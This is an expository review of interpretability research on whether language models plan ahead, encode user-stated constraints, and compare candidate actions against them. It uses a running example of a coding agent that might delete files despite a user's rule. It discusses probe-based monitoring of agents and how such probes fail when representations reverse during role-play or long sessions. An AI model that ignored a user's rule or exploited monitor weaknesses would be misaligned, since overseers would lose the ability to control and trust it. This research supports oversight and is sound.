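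Other researchers have changed the training objective. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several upcoming tokens at each position. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) instead adds the task of predicting the order of upcoming tokens. With five paths of length 5, only a model trained this way reached perfect accuracy, while the multi-token models failed. The amount of data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some reported successes came from models that saw new maps in every batch, which is easier than learning from a fixed set of 200,000.

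*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tested Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation more directly, using a map shaped like a binary tree. Each correct node leads to two others, so the model can't just copy the next one. On this map, models trained with ordinary next-token prediction began to learn the task, although multi-token prediction still did better. This supports the explanation but also narrows the objection, because teacher forcing does the most harm when later tokens follow trivially from earlier ones.

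It is unclear how often real text has this structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories do, because an author must choose a backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve, but they didn't test this. Transcripts of agents may have it too. Once the text contains "I'll move these files to an archive", the commands that follow are easy to predict, and only that first sentence depends on the deletion rule. But the rule helps predict that sentence, since "never delete" makes "archive" more likely. The model can therefore learn the connection gradually, which it couldn't do with the first step on the map.

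### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence that a language model prepares for a later action comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme at the end.

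"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that stands in for parts of the model and expresses their activity as features, each of which is meant to respond to one recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them.

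The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. Of the tokens they tried, the intervention worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases. The earlier words usually led up to it, as in "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", several words before the rhyme.

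Changing the representation of the planned word changed both the ending and the words before it, which is good evidence that the model causally used that representation. The rhyme sound activated words that already satisfied the constraint, so the model didn't need to check a finished candidate against it, and the result isn't evidence that the model did.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some features or because the model doesn't always plan. They present their cases to show that a mechanism exists, not how common it is. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had also been trained beyond next-token prediction, so the results can't show what that objective achieves alone.

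### The same test in open models

Base models are a better test of the next-token objective because they haven't been through instruction tuning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions of nearly all of them. They steered each model towards a different rhyme by intervening on a single token at the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

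That result alone doesn't show preparation. Steering worked most reliably at the last word of the first line, and a model could find the rhyme by not using that word until the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the last word of the second line, hid the first line, and had the model fill the gap. Every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Some of this might come from the subject of the poem, since a line about the night makes "light" a likely ending. But steering towards another rhyme, with the first line unchanged, also shifted the second line's earlier words towards that rhyme.

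*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation causes it both to produce a later word and to write a context that suits that word. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model met this standard over a very short distance. When completing "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant", which caused it to write "an". Suppressing such features made the correct "an" less likely. The smallest models always wrote "a".

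In couplets, however, the same family of models planned little. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end made the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. Steering the larger models towards another rhyme often changed the final word, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. This conflicts somewhat with the finding of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen models but measured the effect differently. If a constraint applies only at a single moment, retrieving it late may be enough. An agent could follow the deletion rule this way, as long as something in the context prompts the model to attend to the rule.

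Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether models store the upcoming rhyme at the line break and then use it from there. Their probes could decode the rhyme at that position in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the best single layer this way produced the other poem's rhyme in 63% of completions, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. No other model they tested, up to 70 billion parameters, showed a clear effect. The other models kept getting the rhyme from the last word of the first line and made little or no use of the information at the line break.

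Two studies of small models found that the models improvised, or at least found no plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which finished it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" had no causal effect until the final word. But the same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The base version of the model also planned, though less effectively, so instruction tuning seems to have refined the ability rather than created it.

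Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude experiment in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a word's feature at the line break had a strong but very short-lived effect. In Gemma 2 2B, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme didn't change. The features may have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation.

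Model size explains part of the disagreement, since both of these studies used small models, but it can't explain why Gemma-3-27B stores a usable rhyme at the line break and a much larger Llama model doesn't. A model that doesn't use the line break may still prepare at another position, so a failed intervention at the line break doesn't rule out planning.

### Predicting behaviour before the first word

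If models prepare for more than rhymes and articles, it might be possible to predict their behavior from their activations before they write anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, to predict something about the finished response from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They calibrated the probes to abstain unless their expected accuracy was about 90%.

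In one experiment the model had to reason in writing and then choose an answer. When the probe was confident, the researchers used its prediction and skipped the reasoning. Over 27 datasets, this reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, the probes also predicted whether the model would refuse. They were confident in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were correct.

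In the experiment closest to a stated constraint, the prompt required an answer in exactly three bullet points or in JSON (a structured data format) with specified fields, and the probe predicted whether the model would comply. Compliance with the JSON instruction was harder to predict. On two of the three datasets, the probe made confident predictions for at least 8% of prompts, and at least 84% of these were correct. On the third, it made no confident predictions. Longer responses were also harder to predict, which suggests that it would be hard to predict what an agent will do after thousands of tokens. The probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

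A probe's success shows that the activations encode information about the later output, but that information need not be a plan. Some questions may provoke long answers that break the format, and a probe can learn to recognise those questions. Hanna and Ameisen make the same point with a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could easily predict its future tokens, although the task requires no planning. Ashok and May didn't test whether changing the activations changed the format. When their probes correctly predicted a violation, the activations contained the predictive information before the model wrote its first word, and the model still broke the format.

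### Why one success does not carry over

These results show that a next-token predictor can prepare for later tokens. The training objective sometimes rewards preparation directly. A model that expects "accountant" will predict "an" more accurately, and even a vague expectation helps. On the star-shaped map, an incomplete backward search doesn't help at all. This difference probably explains much of why the same objective teaches preparation in the first case but not in the second.

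A model that plans ahead in one task may not do so in another. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common in the training data and matter most for reducing prediction error. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry information about a rhyme contribute little when a model prepares an answer to a question. Later training may change this. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output puts more pressure on it to plan, because a bad start can then lower its reward.

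Rhyme is an easy constraint to prepare for. Poems are full of rhymes, the line break signals that one is due, and in Ma and Rui's couplets the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the break. The user's rule about deleting files may appear only once, 20,000 tokens before it matters, with no such signal when it applies. To find out whether a model prepares for a rule like this, researchers have to test it with similar constraints.

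## Is a stated constraint encoded in the activations?

Before asking whether a model uses a rule that it read 20,000 tokens ago, we need to know whether its activations still contain the rule when the delete command comes up, and researchers usually test this with probes. But "the constraint" can mean several different properties. A probe that reads the activations just before the delete command could predict:

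- *which constraint the user gave*, for example a rule about deletions rather than one about writing in French
- *whether the session satisfies it so far*, for example whether the user has approved the deletion of this folder
- *whether the model will satisfy it*, meaning whether it is about to ask or about to delete

The training labels for these probes come from different parts of the text. The prompt shows which constraint the user gave, the text so far shows that constraint's current status, and only what the model writes later shows whether it complies. Success with one probe doesn't imply success with another, because the activations could encode the full rule but nothing about the user's approval.

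### Which constraint the user gave

An ordinary probe chooses from a fixed list of labels, but users can state any constraint. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a language model to write out the instructions it recovers from another model's activations. The target model, Qwen3.5-9B, first responded to a prompt containing several instructions. The researchers then took the residual stream at layer 16 for the last 128 tokens of the response, excluding all prompt tokens. A trained projection converted these vectors into input for a second, lightly modified copy of the model, which listed the instructions as bullet points without seeing any of the text. Training rewarded this copy for each instruction it recovered and penalised it for those it made up.

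On 1,000 test prompts, PRISM recovered 76.7% of the instructions, compared with 53.6% for the best earlier method of this kind. About 2% of its bullet points had no support in the prompt or the response. On the quarter of prompts that set constraints on role, style, format or topic, PRISM recovered 76.1% of the instructions.

Much of this could come from the response itself, since a reply in French reveals the instruction to write in French. GPT-5.5, which was given only the text of the response, recovered 59.0% of all instructions and 44.4% of those in the prompts with behavioural constraints. But GPT-5.5 had no special training for the task, so its lower score doesn't prove that the activations contain more than the text.

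In a more direct test, Gressel and colleagues kept the response fixed and recomputed its activations while preventing the response positions from attending to the prompt. For the prompts with behavioural constraints, recovery fell from 76.1% to 48.1%, close to what GPT-5.5 recovered from the text. It fell to 32.2% when they replaced the user's prompt with a neutral placeholder. This suggests that attention heads bring information about the constraints from the prompt to later positions. The researchers caution that both changes also created conditions that were absent from PRISM's training, which may account for part of the fall.

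PRISM's labels record what the prompt instructed, whether or not the model obeyed. On one set of 1,500 harmful requests, the target model never complied, yet PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions. So finding the deletion rule in an agent's activations would not show that the agent was about to follow it. The main test prompts were only about 1,000 tokens long, and Gressel and colleagues warn that recovery may get worse when a relevant instruction is far from the activations PRISM reads.

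PRISM can combine 128 vectors in complicated ways, so its success doesn't show what format the information has. Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which a linear probe can find. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested this on instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym". They used 200 rephrasings of each instruction and recorded the activations of OLMo-2 models at the final punctuation mark, before the model had read the adjective. A linear probe identified the instruction with over 98% accuracy, even in base models. This isn't surprising, because the probe reads the activations immediately after the words of the instruction.

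Their patching results are more informative. They copied the activations at the punctuation mark into a run where a filler token replaced the instruction, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Patching two layers at once had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together:

effect(i and j) > effect(i) + effect(j)

The instructions are therefore linearly separable, but their effects on the answer don't simply add up across layers. A researcher who patches one layer at a time could wrongly conclude that a representation of a constraint has almost no effect.

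He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, found that an instruction also involves more than one feature. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector of activations as a few active features out of tens of thousands. For each instruction they compared 800 inputs with and without it, in six wordings that included Chinese, German and Japanese, and gave every feature j the score

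Cⱼ = share of inputs where j is off without the instruction and on with it

For the instruction "Translate the sentence to French", one high-scoring feature responded to language names and phrases like "translated from". But adding that feature alone to a run without the instruction never produced a translation. Adding about 15 features together worked best, but still produced a fully correct response only about a quarter of the time.

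The features were also more active and more consistent when the instruction came after the text to be translated than when it came before. He and colleagues read the activations at the last token, so the instruction was closer to that point when it came after the text. The difference may be an effect of distance over a very short text, although the order of the prompt changed too.

### Whether the session satisfies it so far

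Chen and Wan (2023), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to read the status of a constraint from a model's activations. They asked four open models with 7 billion parameters to write sentences containing up to five given keywords. They suspected that models keep a "constraint completion state", a running record of what they have done so far. To test this, they trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict, at every token of the response, how many keywords the model had already used. For example, with the keywords "head", "shave", "chair" and "sit", the count rises from 0 to 4 over the response "She sat in the chair and he shaved her head". The correlation between the predicted and true counts ranged from 0.845 to 0.898 across the four models.

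A probe that read only the token's position would also do well, because the count can only rise as the sentence goes on. In the example sentence, position alone correlates with the count at 0.97, though the figure would be lower across many sentences of different lengths. Chen and Wan report no position-only baseline, so their result can't show that the models keep track of the keywords. A good score would be harder to get from position alone for the deletion rule, because the user may approve a deletion at any point or never.

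Planning puzzles provide a better test, since whether an action is legal depends on what earlier actions did. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave Qwen3.5 models such puzzles with candidate answers. They compared each model's judgement of a candidate with the prediction of a linear probe trained on the model's activations. On average, the probes were right in 66% of cases and the models in 50%. In 32.0% of the samples the probe was right and the model wrong. The reverse must therefore have happened in about 16%, so the probe wasn't simply a more accurate version of the model's judgement.

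The probes reached 88% on the question of which state results from an action, but only about 58% on whether an action could ever become possible from the current situation. On the first question, they were right where the model was wrong in 45.0% of the samples. The agent in the running example mostly needs to answer the first kind of question, which resembles asking whether the user's last message granted permission. The second kind resembles asking whether any sequence of steps could lead to a permitted deletion.

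### Whether the model will comply

Heo and colleagues ask in the title of a 2024 paper whether models internally "know" when they follow instructions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite it as a study of whether a particular dimension yields instruction-following behaviour. If such a dimension exists, researchers need to test it separately on new tasks and on new types of instruction, because a dimension that separates responses that follow keyword instructions from those that don't may transfer from emails to stories but not to a rule about deleting files.

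Ashok and May's probes had mixed success at predicting compliance with a JSON instruction. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt for a related task, predicting whether a model will solve a mathematics or programming problem. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

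With GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly and 0.64 when it reasoned at length, even though longer reasoning raised the share of solved problems from 86.6% to 92.0%. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 with long reasoning, so some of the information was present in a form less accessible to the linear probe. A classifier given only how often each word occurs in the question had an AUROC of 0.68 with brief reasoning and 0.58 with long reasoning, which is 0.10 and 0.06 below the linear probe. For one of the programming models, the probe reached 0.91 and the word-frequency classifier 0.86. Most of what these probes predict can therefore be predicted from the wording of the question.

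*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) links the encoding of instructions themselves to success, but in world action models, which act on visual input, rather than chat models. For 36 instructions per model, it compared how accurately a probe identified the instructed target in the first frame with how often the model succeeded over 20 attempts. Instructions with higher probe scores had higher success rates, after adjusting for which model carried them out. But an instruction that is easy to decode may also be easy to carry out for some other reason. A more informative test compares the same instructions across two versions of the model. The correlation between the change in probe score and the change in success rate was 0.36, which was not statistically significant.

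### What a probe score has to beat

The minimum is the score a guesser would get without looking at the activations. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much this minimum depends on the choice of guesser. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The prompt never mentioned the constraint, so the study is about rules stored in the weights, but the statistical problem is the same for stated constraints. Probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the five ingredients the finished recipe would leave out.

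The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. A guesser who gives the same, most common answer for every ingredient is right 65.0% of the time, which makes the probe look very good. But some ingredients are nearly always absent and others nearly always present. Heavy cream was missing from 94% of the recipes, for example, and garlic from only 19%. A guesser who knows these rates, and nothing about the dish, is right 77.4% of the time. That leaves the probe an advantage of 6.4 percentage points. (The rate for garlic is also hard to reconcile with another of Agarwal's figures, that over 90% of the fine-tuned models' recipes contained none of the five. It is unclear how far the constraint was in force in the recipes the probe learned from.)

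This control matters for every result reported as plain accuracy. For example, Ashok and May's figure of at least 84% for confident predictions about JSON is only impressive if the more common outcome, compliance or non-compliance, occurred in well under 84% of those cases. AUROC isn't affected in the same way, because giving every case the same score yields 0.5 whatever the compliance rate.

Even the remaining 6.4-point advantage may be unrelated to the constraint. A Scandinavian salmon dish contains no soy sauce whether or not anyone has forbidden it, so a probe can predict the omission by recognising the dish. Nearly all of the advantage came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between cuisines. Agarwal suggests repeating the experiment where a program can determine whether the constraint applies, such as a rule against using an outdated library function in code. A probe for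 the deletion rule has the same weakness, because it could learn that deletions happen in sessions about cleaning up disks rather than writing documentation, without using any information about the rule.

Agarwal also asked the model which ingredients it would personally use. The answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than any probe, so the probe didn't reveal anything the model couldn't express. But when asked which ingredients they would avoid, the fine-tuned models named on average only 0.16 or 0.07 of the five, depending on the training method, compared with 0.48 before fine-tuning. The models acted on a rule that they couldn't list on request, so a single question about their constraints would have missed it.

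When a probe succeeds on activations from a finished answer, another possible explanation is that the answer's text already contains the information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write the conclusion of a logical argument and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the text features reached an AUROC of 0.947 on new arguments, while the probe reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are visible in the text. Four measures of the problem's difficulty, including prompt length, also beat every probe that read activations from before the answer began.

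The labels were also a problem. Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords, so their labels partly reflected the wording of the text, and any activations that reflected the wording seemed to encode correctness. Chen and Wan's labels are safer because a keyword either appears or doesn't. But their probe reads positions where the model has just processed those words, so it needs to be compared with a baseline that uses the visible text as well as one that uses position. PRISM's test with blocked attention was partly a control for the same problem. The result of Lugoloobi and colleagues beats a word-frequency baseline by a small margin, but they didn't show that it would beat baselines using every other measure of difficulty.

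Villuri and colleagues then switched to a yes/no task so that the answer itself would not reveal anything. The model was given premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to answer whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others each contained a single error. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES every time, but a probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for argument structures absent from the probe's training data.

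But some wrong conclusions sound wrong whatever the premises are. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, so much of the original score came from the candidate conclusion alone. On errors that swapped two participants' roles, which kept the words the same and the sentence plausible, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. This is good evidence that the model had compared the candidate with the premises. A deletion probe needs the same test, because if it flags `rm` equally often when the user's rule is missing, it is detecting risky commands rather than violations.

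The same task shows why a wrong answer doesn't imply that the verdict was hidden. A model answers YES when it gives YES a higher logit than NO. For Qwen3-0.6B this was always the case, but the difference between the logits, the margin, was larger for valid conclusions. So the model's output already separated the two groups fairly well, and only the threshold was in the wrong place. Moving it, with no access to the inner activations, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. In larger models, the probe had almost nothing to add:

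| Model | Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

This matters most for the planning study. A model that always answers "valid" would score 50% on a balanced set of candidates, which is the average that Huang and colleagues found for the models' own verdicts. Some of the gap between 50% and 66% could therefore come from badly placed thresholds, and some of the probes' success could come from candidates that look wrong regardless of the constraint. The information would still be real in either case, but the account of what it is and where it gets lost would change. For the coding agent, the corresponding baseline is the probability that the model gives to asking instead of deleting. If that probability rises when the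 rule applies, but not enough to change the action, the rule is already affecting the output. If it doesn't rise and a well-controlled probe still detects the violation, the information is lost between the probed activations and the output, and finding where requires patching on the failed trials.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

All these controls apply to one set of activations at one stage of a session. A monitor would have to work at every stage, and for that the direction it reads has to keep its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this can fail. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, with nothing else in the context. They then asked questions after various conversations and computed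 the difference

φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)

where φ is the probe's score. The sum of these differences over a set of questions is positive if the probe still works and negative if it has the two kinds of answer the wrong way round.

After a user had declared an "opposite day" and the model had given two false answers, the sum was negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. These probes may have learned only which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data to make the probe's direction track factuality in both settings. This more robust probe still reversed during role-play, in one conversation about the model's consciousness and another in which the model came to describe itself as a god. It reversed only for questions related to the conversation, while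 scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

This also happened when the model replayed a script written by another model. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth with each change of side. Science fiction stories had much weaker effects. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing, which fits with the changes in its answers. After the conversation about spiritual powers, for example, its accuracy on questions about that topic fell from 77.8% to 0%. The researchers also found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

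*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that putting an instruction to assess truth in the prompt is enough to change the directions that probes find. A probe trained on one type of arithmetic statement transferred poorly to factual statements without the instruction, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 on them with it.

Neither study tested a constraint, and a rule about files may have a more stable representation than claims about the model's own consciousness. But the pattern is a problem for monitoring agents, because scores held steady on general questions and reversed on those relevant to the conversation. Late in a session, a violation probe could work perfectly on stock examples and still give wrong readings for the folder the agent has been discussing for an hour. If a probe trained on short sessions fails at 20,000 tokens, the model may have lost the constraint,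 or it may now represent it along a different direction. Training a second probe on activations from long sessions can help distinguish these cases. If that probe succeeds on new sessions and passes the controls, the activations still encoded the constraint.

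## How does a model compare a candidate action with a constraint?

A probe can show that a model's activations differ between violations and permitted steps, but not how the model computes that difference. To learn how, researchers need a hypothesis about the computation, including its intermediate results, and a way to change those results one at a time. They have traced comparisons this way in a model that judges whether a price lies between two stated amounts, and in another that judges whether the next word still fits on the line. Both models compare numbers, which is simpler than comparing a delete command with an instruction to ask first.

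### An algorithm as a hypothesis

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, a price and two bounds. The model had to answer "Yes" if the price lay within the bounds and "No" otherwise. With bounds of $1.30 and $8.55 and a price of $3.50, for example, the right answer is "Yes". Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

The obvious method is to test whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. But a model could also calculate the mid-point of the bounds, 4.925, and answer "Yes" if the price is no further from it than half the width of the interval. Here the price is 1.425 away and half the width is 3.625, so the answer is again "Yes". The two methods give the same answer for every price, so they can be told apart only by their intermediate calculations.

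*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the network and the algorithm are both sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

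τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

where ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to i. In words, it makes no difference whether one changes the network and translates the outcome, or makes the matching change in the algorithm and runs that instead. So the algorithm has to predict what the network would answer if one of its intermediate results were different, as well as what it actually answers.

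An *interchange intervention* replaces a result in one run with the corresponding result from a run on another prompt. In the run with the price of 3.50, both tests are true. Suppose the other prompt has bounds of 4.00 and 9.00 and a price of 2.00, so its lower-bound test is false. Copying that false result into the run with the price of 3.50 should change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

This outcome isn't conclusive, because the copied activations might simply contain the other run's answer, which was also "No". A different pair of prompts rules that out:

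| Run | Bounds | Price | Above the lower bound? | Below the upper bound? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 to 9.00 | 2.00 | no | yes | No |
| B | 1.00 to 5.00 | 9.50 | yes | no | No |
| A, with B's lower-bound result | | | yes | yes | Yes |

Neither run contains a "Yes" to copy. If the combined run produces one, the model probably put B's lower-bound result together with A's upper-bound result. Wu and colleagues drew their pairs at random, so the pairs include such cases. They measured success by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

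### Finding the intermediate result

To make the swap, the researchers first had to find the part of the activations that holds the result of the lower-bound test. No single neuron need hold it, because networks usually spread a piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, therefore looks for a new set of coordinates in which the result stands apart from everything else:

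1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream at the same layer and position. In Alpaca this is a vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R. This changes the coordinates but loses no information.
3. Replace some of the first vector's new coordinates with those of the second.
4. Rotate the mixed vector back and let the model finish its run.
5. Compare the model's answer with the one the algorithm predicts for this swap, and adjust R to bring the two closer. Alpaca's own weights stay the same throughout.

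In symbols, the mixed vector is

h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h₁ + m ∘ R h₂]

where h₁ and h₂ are the two recorded vectors, ∘ multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, and m is 1 for the coordinates to replace and 0 for the rest.

In the original DAS, researchers had to choose the number of coordinates to replace in advance, and trying every number up to 4,096 would take far too long. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns that number. At first m can take values between 0 and 1, so that training can move the edge of the replaced block gradually. The values then move toward 0 or 1 until each coordinate is either replaced or left alone. When the search succeeded, an intermediate result took up only 5–10% of the coordinates.

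### What Alpaca computes

Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly. They searched seven layers at several positions in the prompt. As a baseline, they repeated the swaps with random rotations.

| Algorithm | Intermediate result | Best intervention accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
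| Left and right boundary | the results of both tests | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | the mid-point of the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two bounds, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Only the two boundary algorithms reached the model's own accuracy of 85%. A swap can exceed that figure when it happens to put the model in a better state. The gap between the boundary algorithms and the others is wider when measured against the baselines. The boundary algorithms gained 36 to 40 percentage points over random rotations, while the others gained 10 to 12. The two boundary algorithms are compatible, since the simpler one just leaves the upper-bound test inside the final step.

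The test results were easiest to find at layer 10 of 32, a token or two after the price. Alpaca then seems to copy them to the last position of the prompt, where it writes the answer. It therefore appears to finish the comparison well before it has to respond.

A rotation with millions of adjustable numbers might fit one set of prompts by accident, so Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 and tested it on prompts with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. Intervention accuracy was 0.94 on the old bounds and 0.95 on the new ones, so the coordinates hold the outcome of the comparison rather than particular amounts. Accuracy was still 0.83 when irrelevant sentences preceded the instruction.

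It was also 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", but this time the swaps stopped working in the last few layers at the final position. Before those layers, the model apparently represents the verdict separately from the word that will express it. A check on an agent's actions would need this separation, because after the verdict "this step breaks the rule", the agent might ask a question in one session and run a different command in another.

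### Whether the next word fits on the line

Boundless DAS locates the result of a comparison but doesn't show how the model arrives at it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces that operation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by studying how the model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, such as old emails or source code. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how long each line is. It also has to infer the width limit from the earlier lines, so the constraint is given by example rather than stated. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model put the breaks in the right places.

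In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", the line will have 46 characters, including the space before the word. If it is "aluminum", the line would have 51, so the model should start a new line first.

Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position on a curve. The curve lies mostly in a space of about six dimensions, which capture 95% of the variation in the average activations for the different counts. At each newline token, Haiku represents the width of the line that just ended as a position on a similar curve. An attention head compares the count with the width. Its attention to a newline depends on the dot product of a query, computed from the count, and a key, computed from the width.

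The curve matters because of how this product behaves. If the model stored a count i and a width k as distances along a straight line, their product would simply grow as either number grew, and nothing special would happen when they were nearly equal. But suppose it stored them as angles on a circle, iθ and kθ, and the head turned one of them by εθ. The product would then be

cos((k − i − ε)θ)

which is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters are left. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the heads exploit it in the same way. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's own matrices have transformed them, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. So retrieving the constraint and comparing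 the current state with it are a single operation here, because how strongly the head attends to the newline already depends on how close the limit is.

A single head can't measure the remaining space. The first head Gurnee and colleagues describe responds much the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses about three heads with different values of ε, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter.

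The last step brings in the candidate. As with planned rhymes, the model represents the word it is about to write before it writes it. The remaining space r and the length w of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary at

r − w = 0

separates the words that fit from those that don't. Using only three dimensions of the activations, the researchers predicted with an AUROC of 0.91 whether a line break should come next. In the "aluminum" prompt, the features for the coming word and for the approaching edge jointly activate another feature, which makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Haiku does not, however, seem to transfer the probability of every word that is too long to the line break. The check may cover only the likeliest word.

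### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account by changing the model's activations. In the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the part that represents the count of 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, as did replacing the estimate of the remaining space. When they deleted the count, the model's predictions got much worse where a line break was due but hardly changed elsewhere.

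They also disrupted the comparison by changing the prompt. The heads that measure a line normally attend from one newline to the previous one. But in records of code changes, the symbols "@@" mark a place where it can make sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well, and the model became worse at predicting a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly looked like code or delimiters. The same method also led the model to misjudge which of two pieces of text was shorter when it was asked directly.

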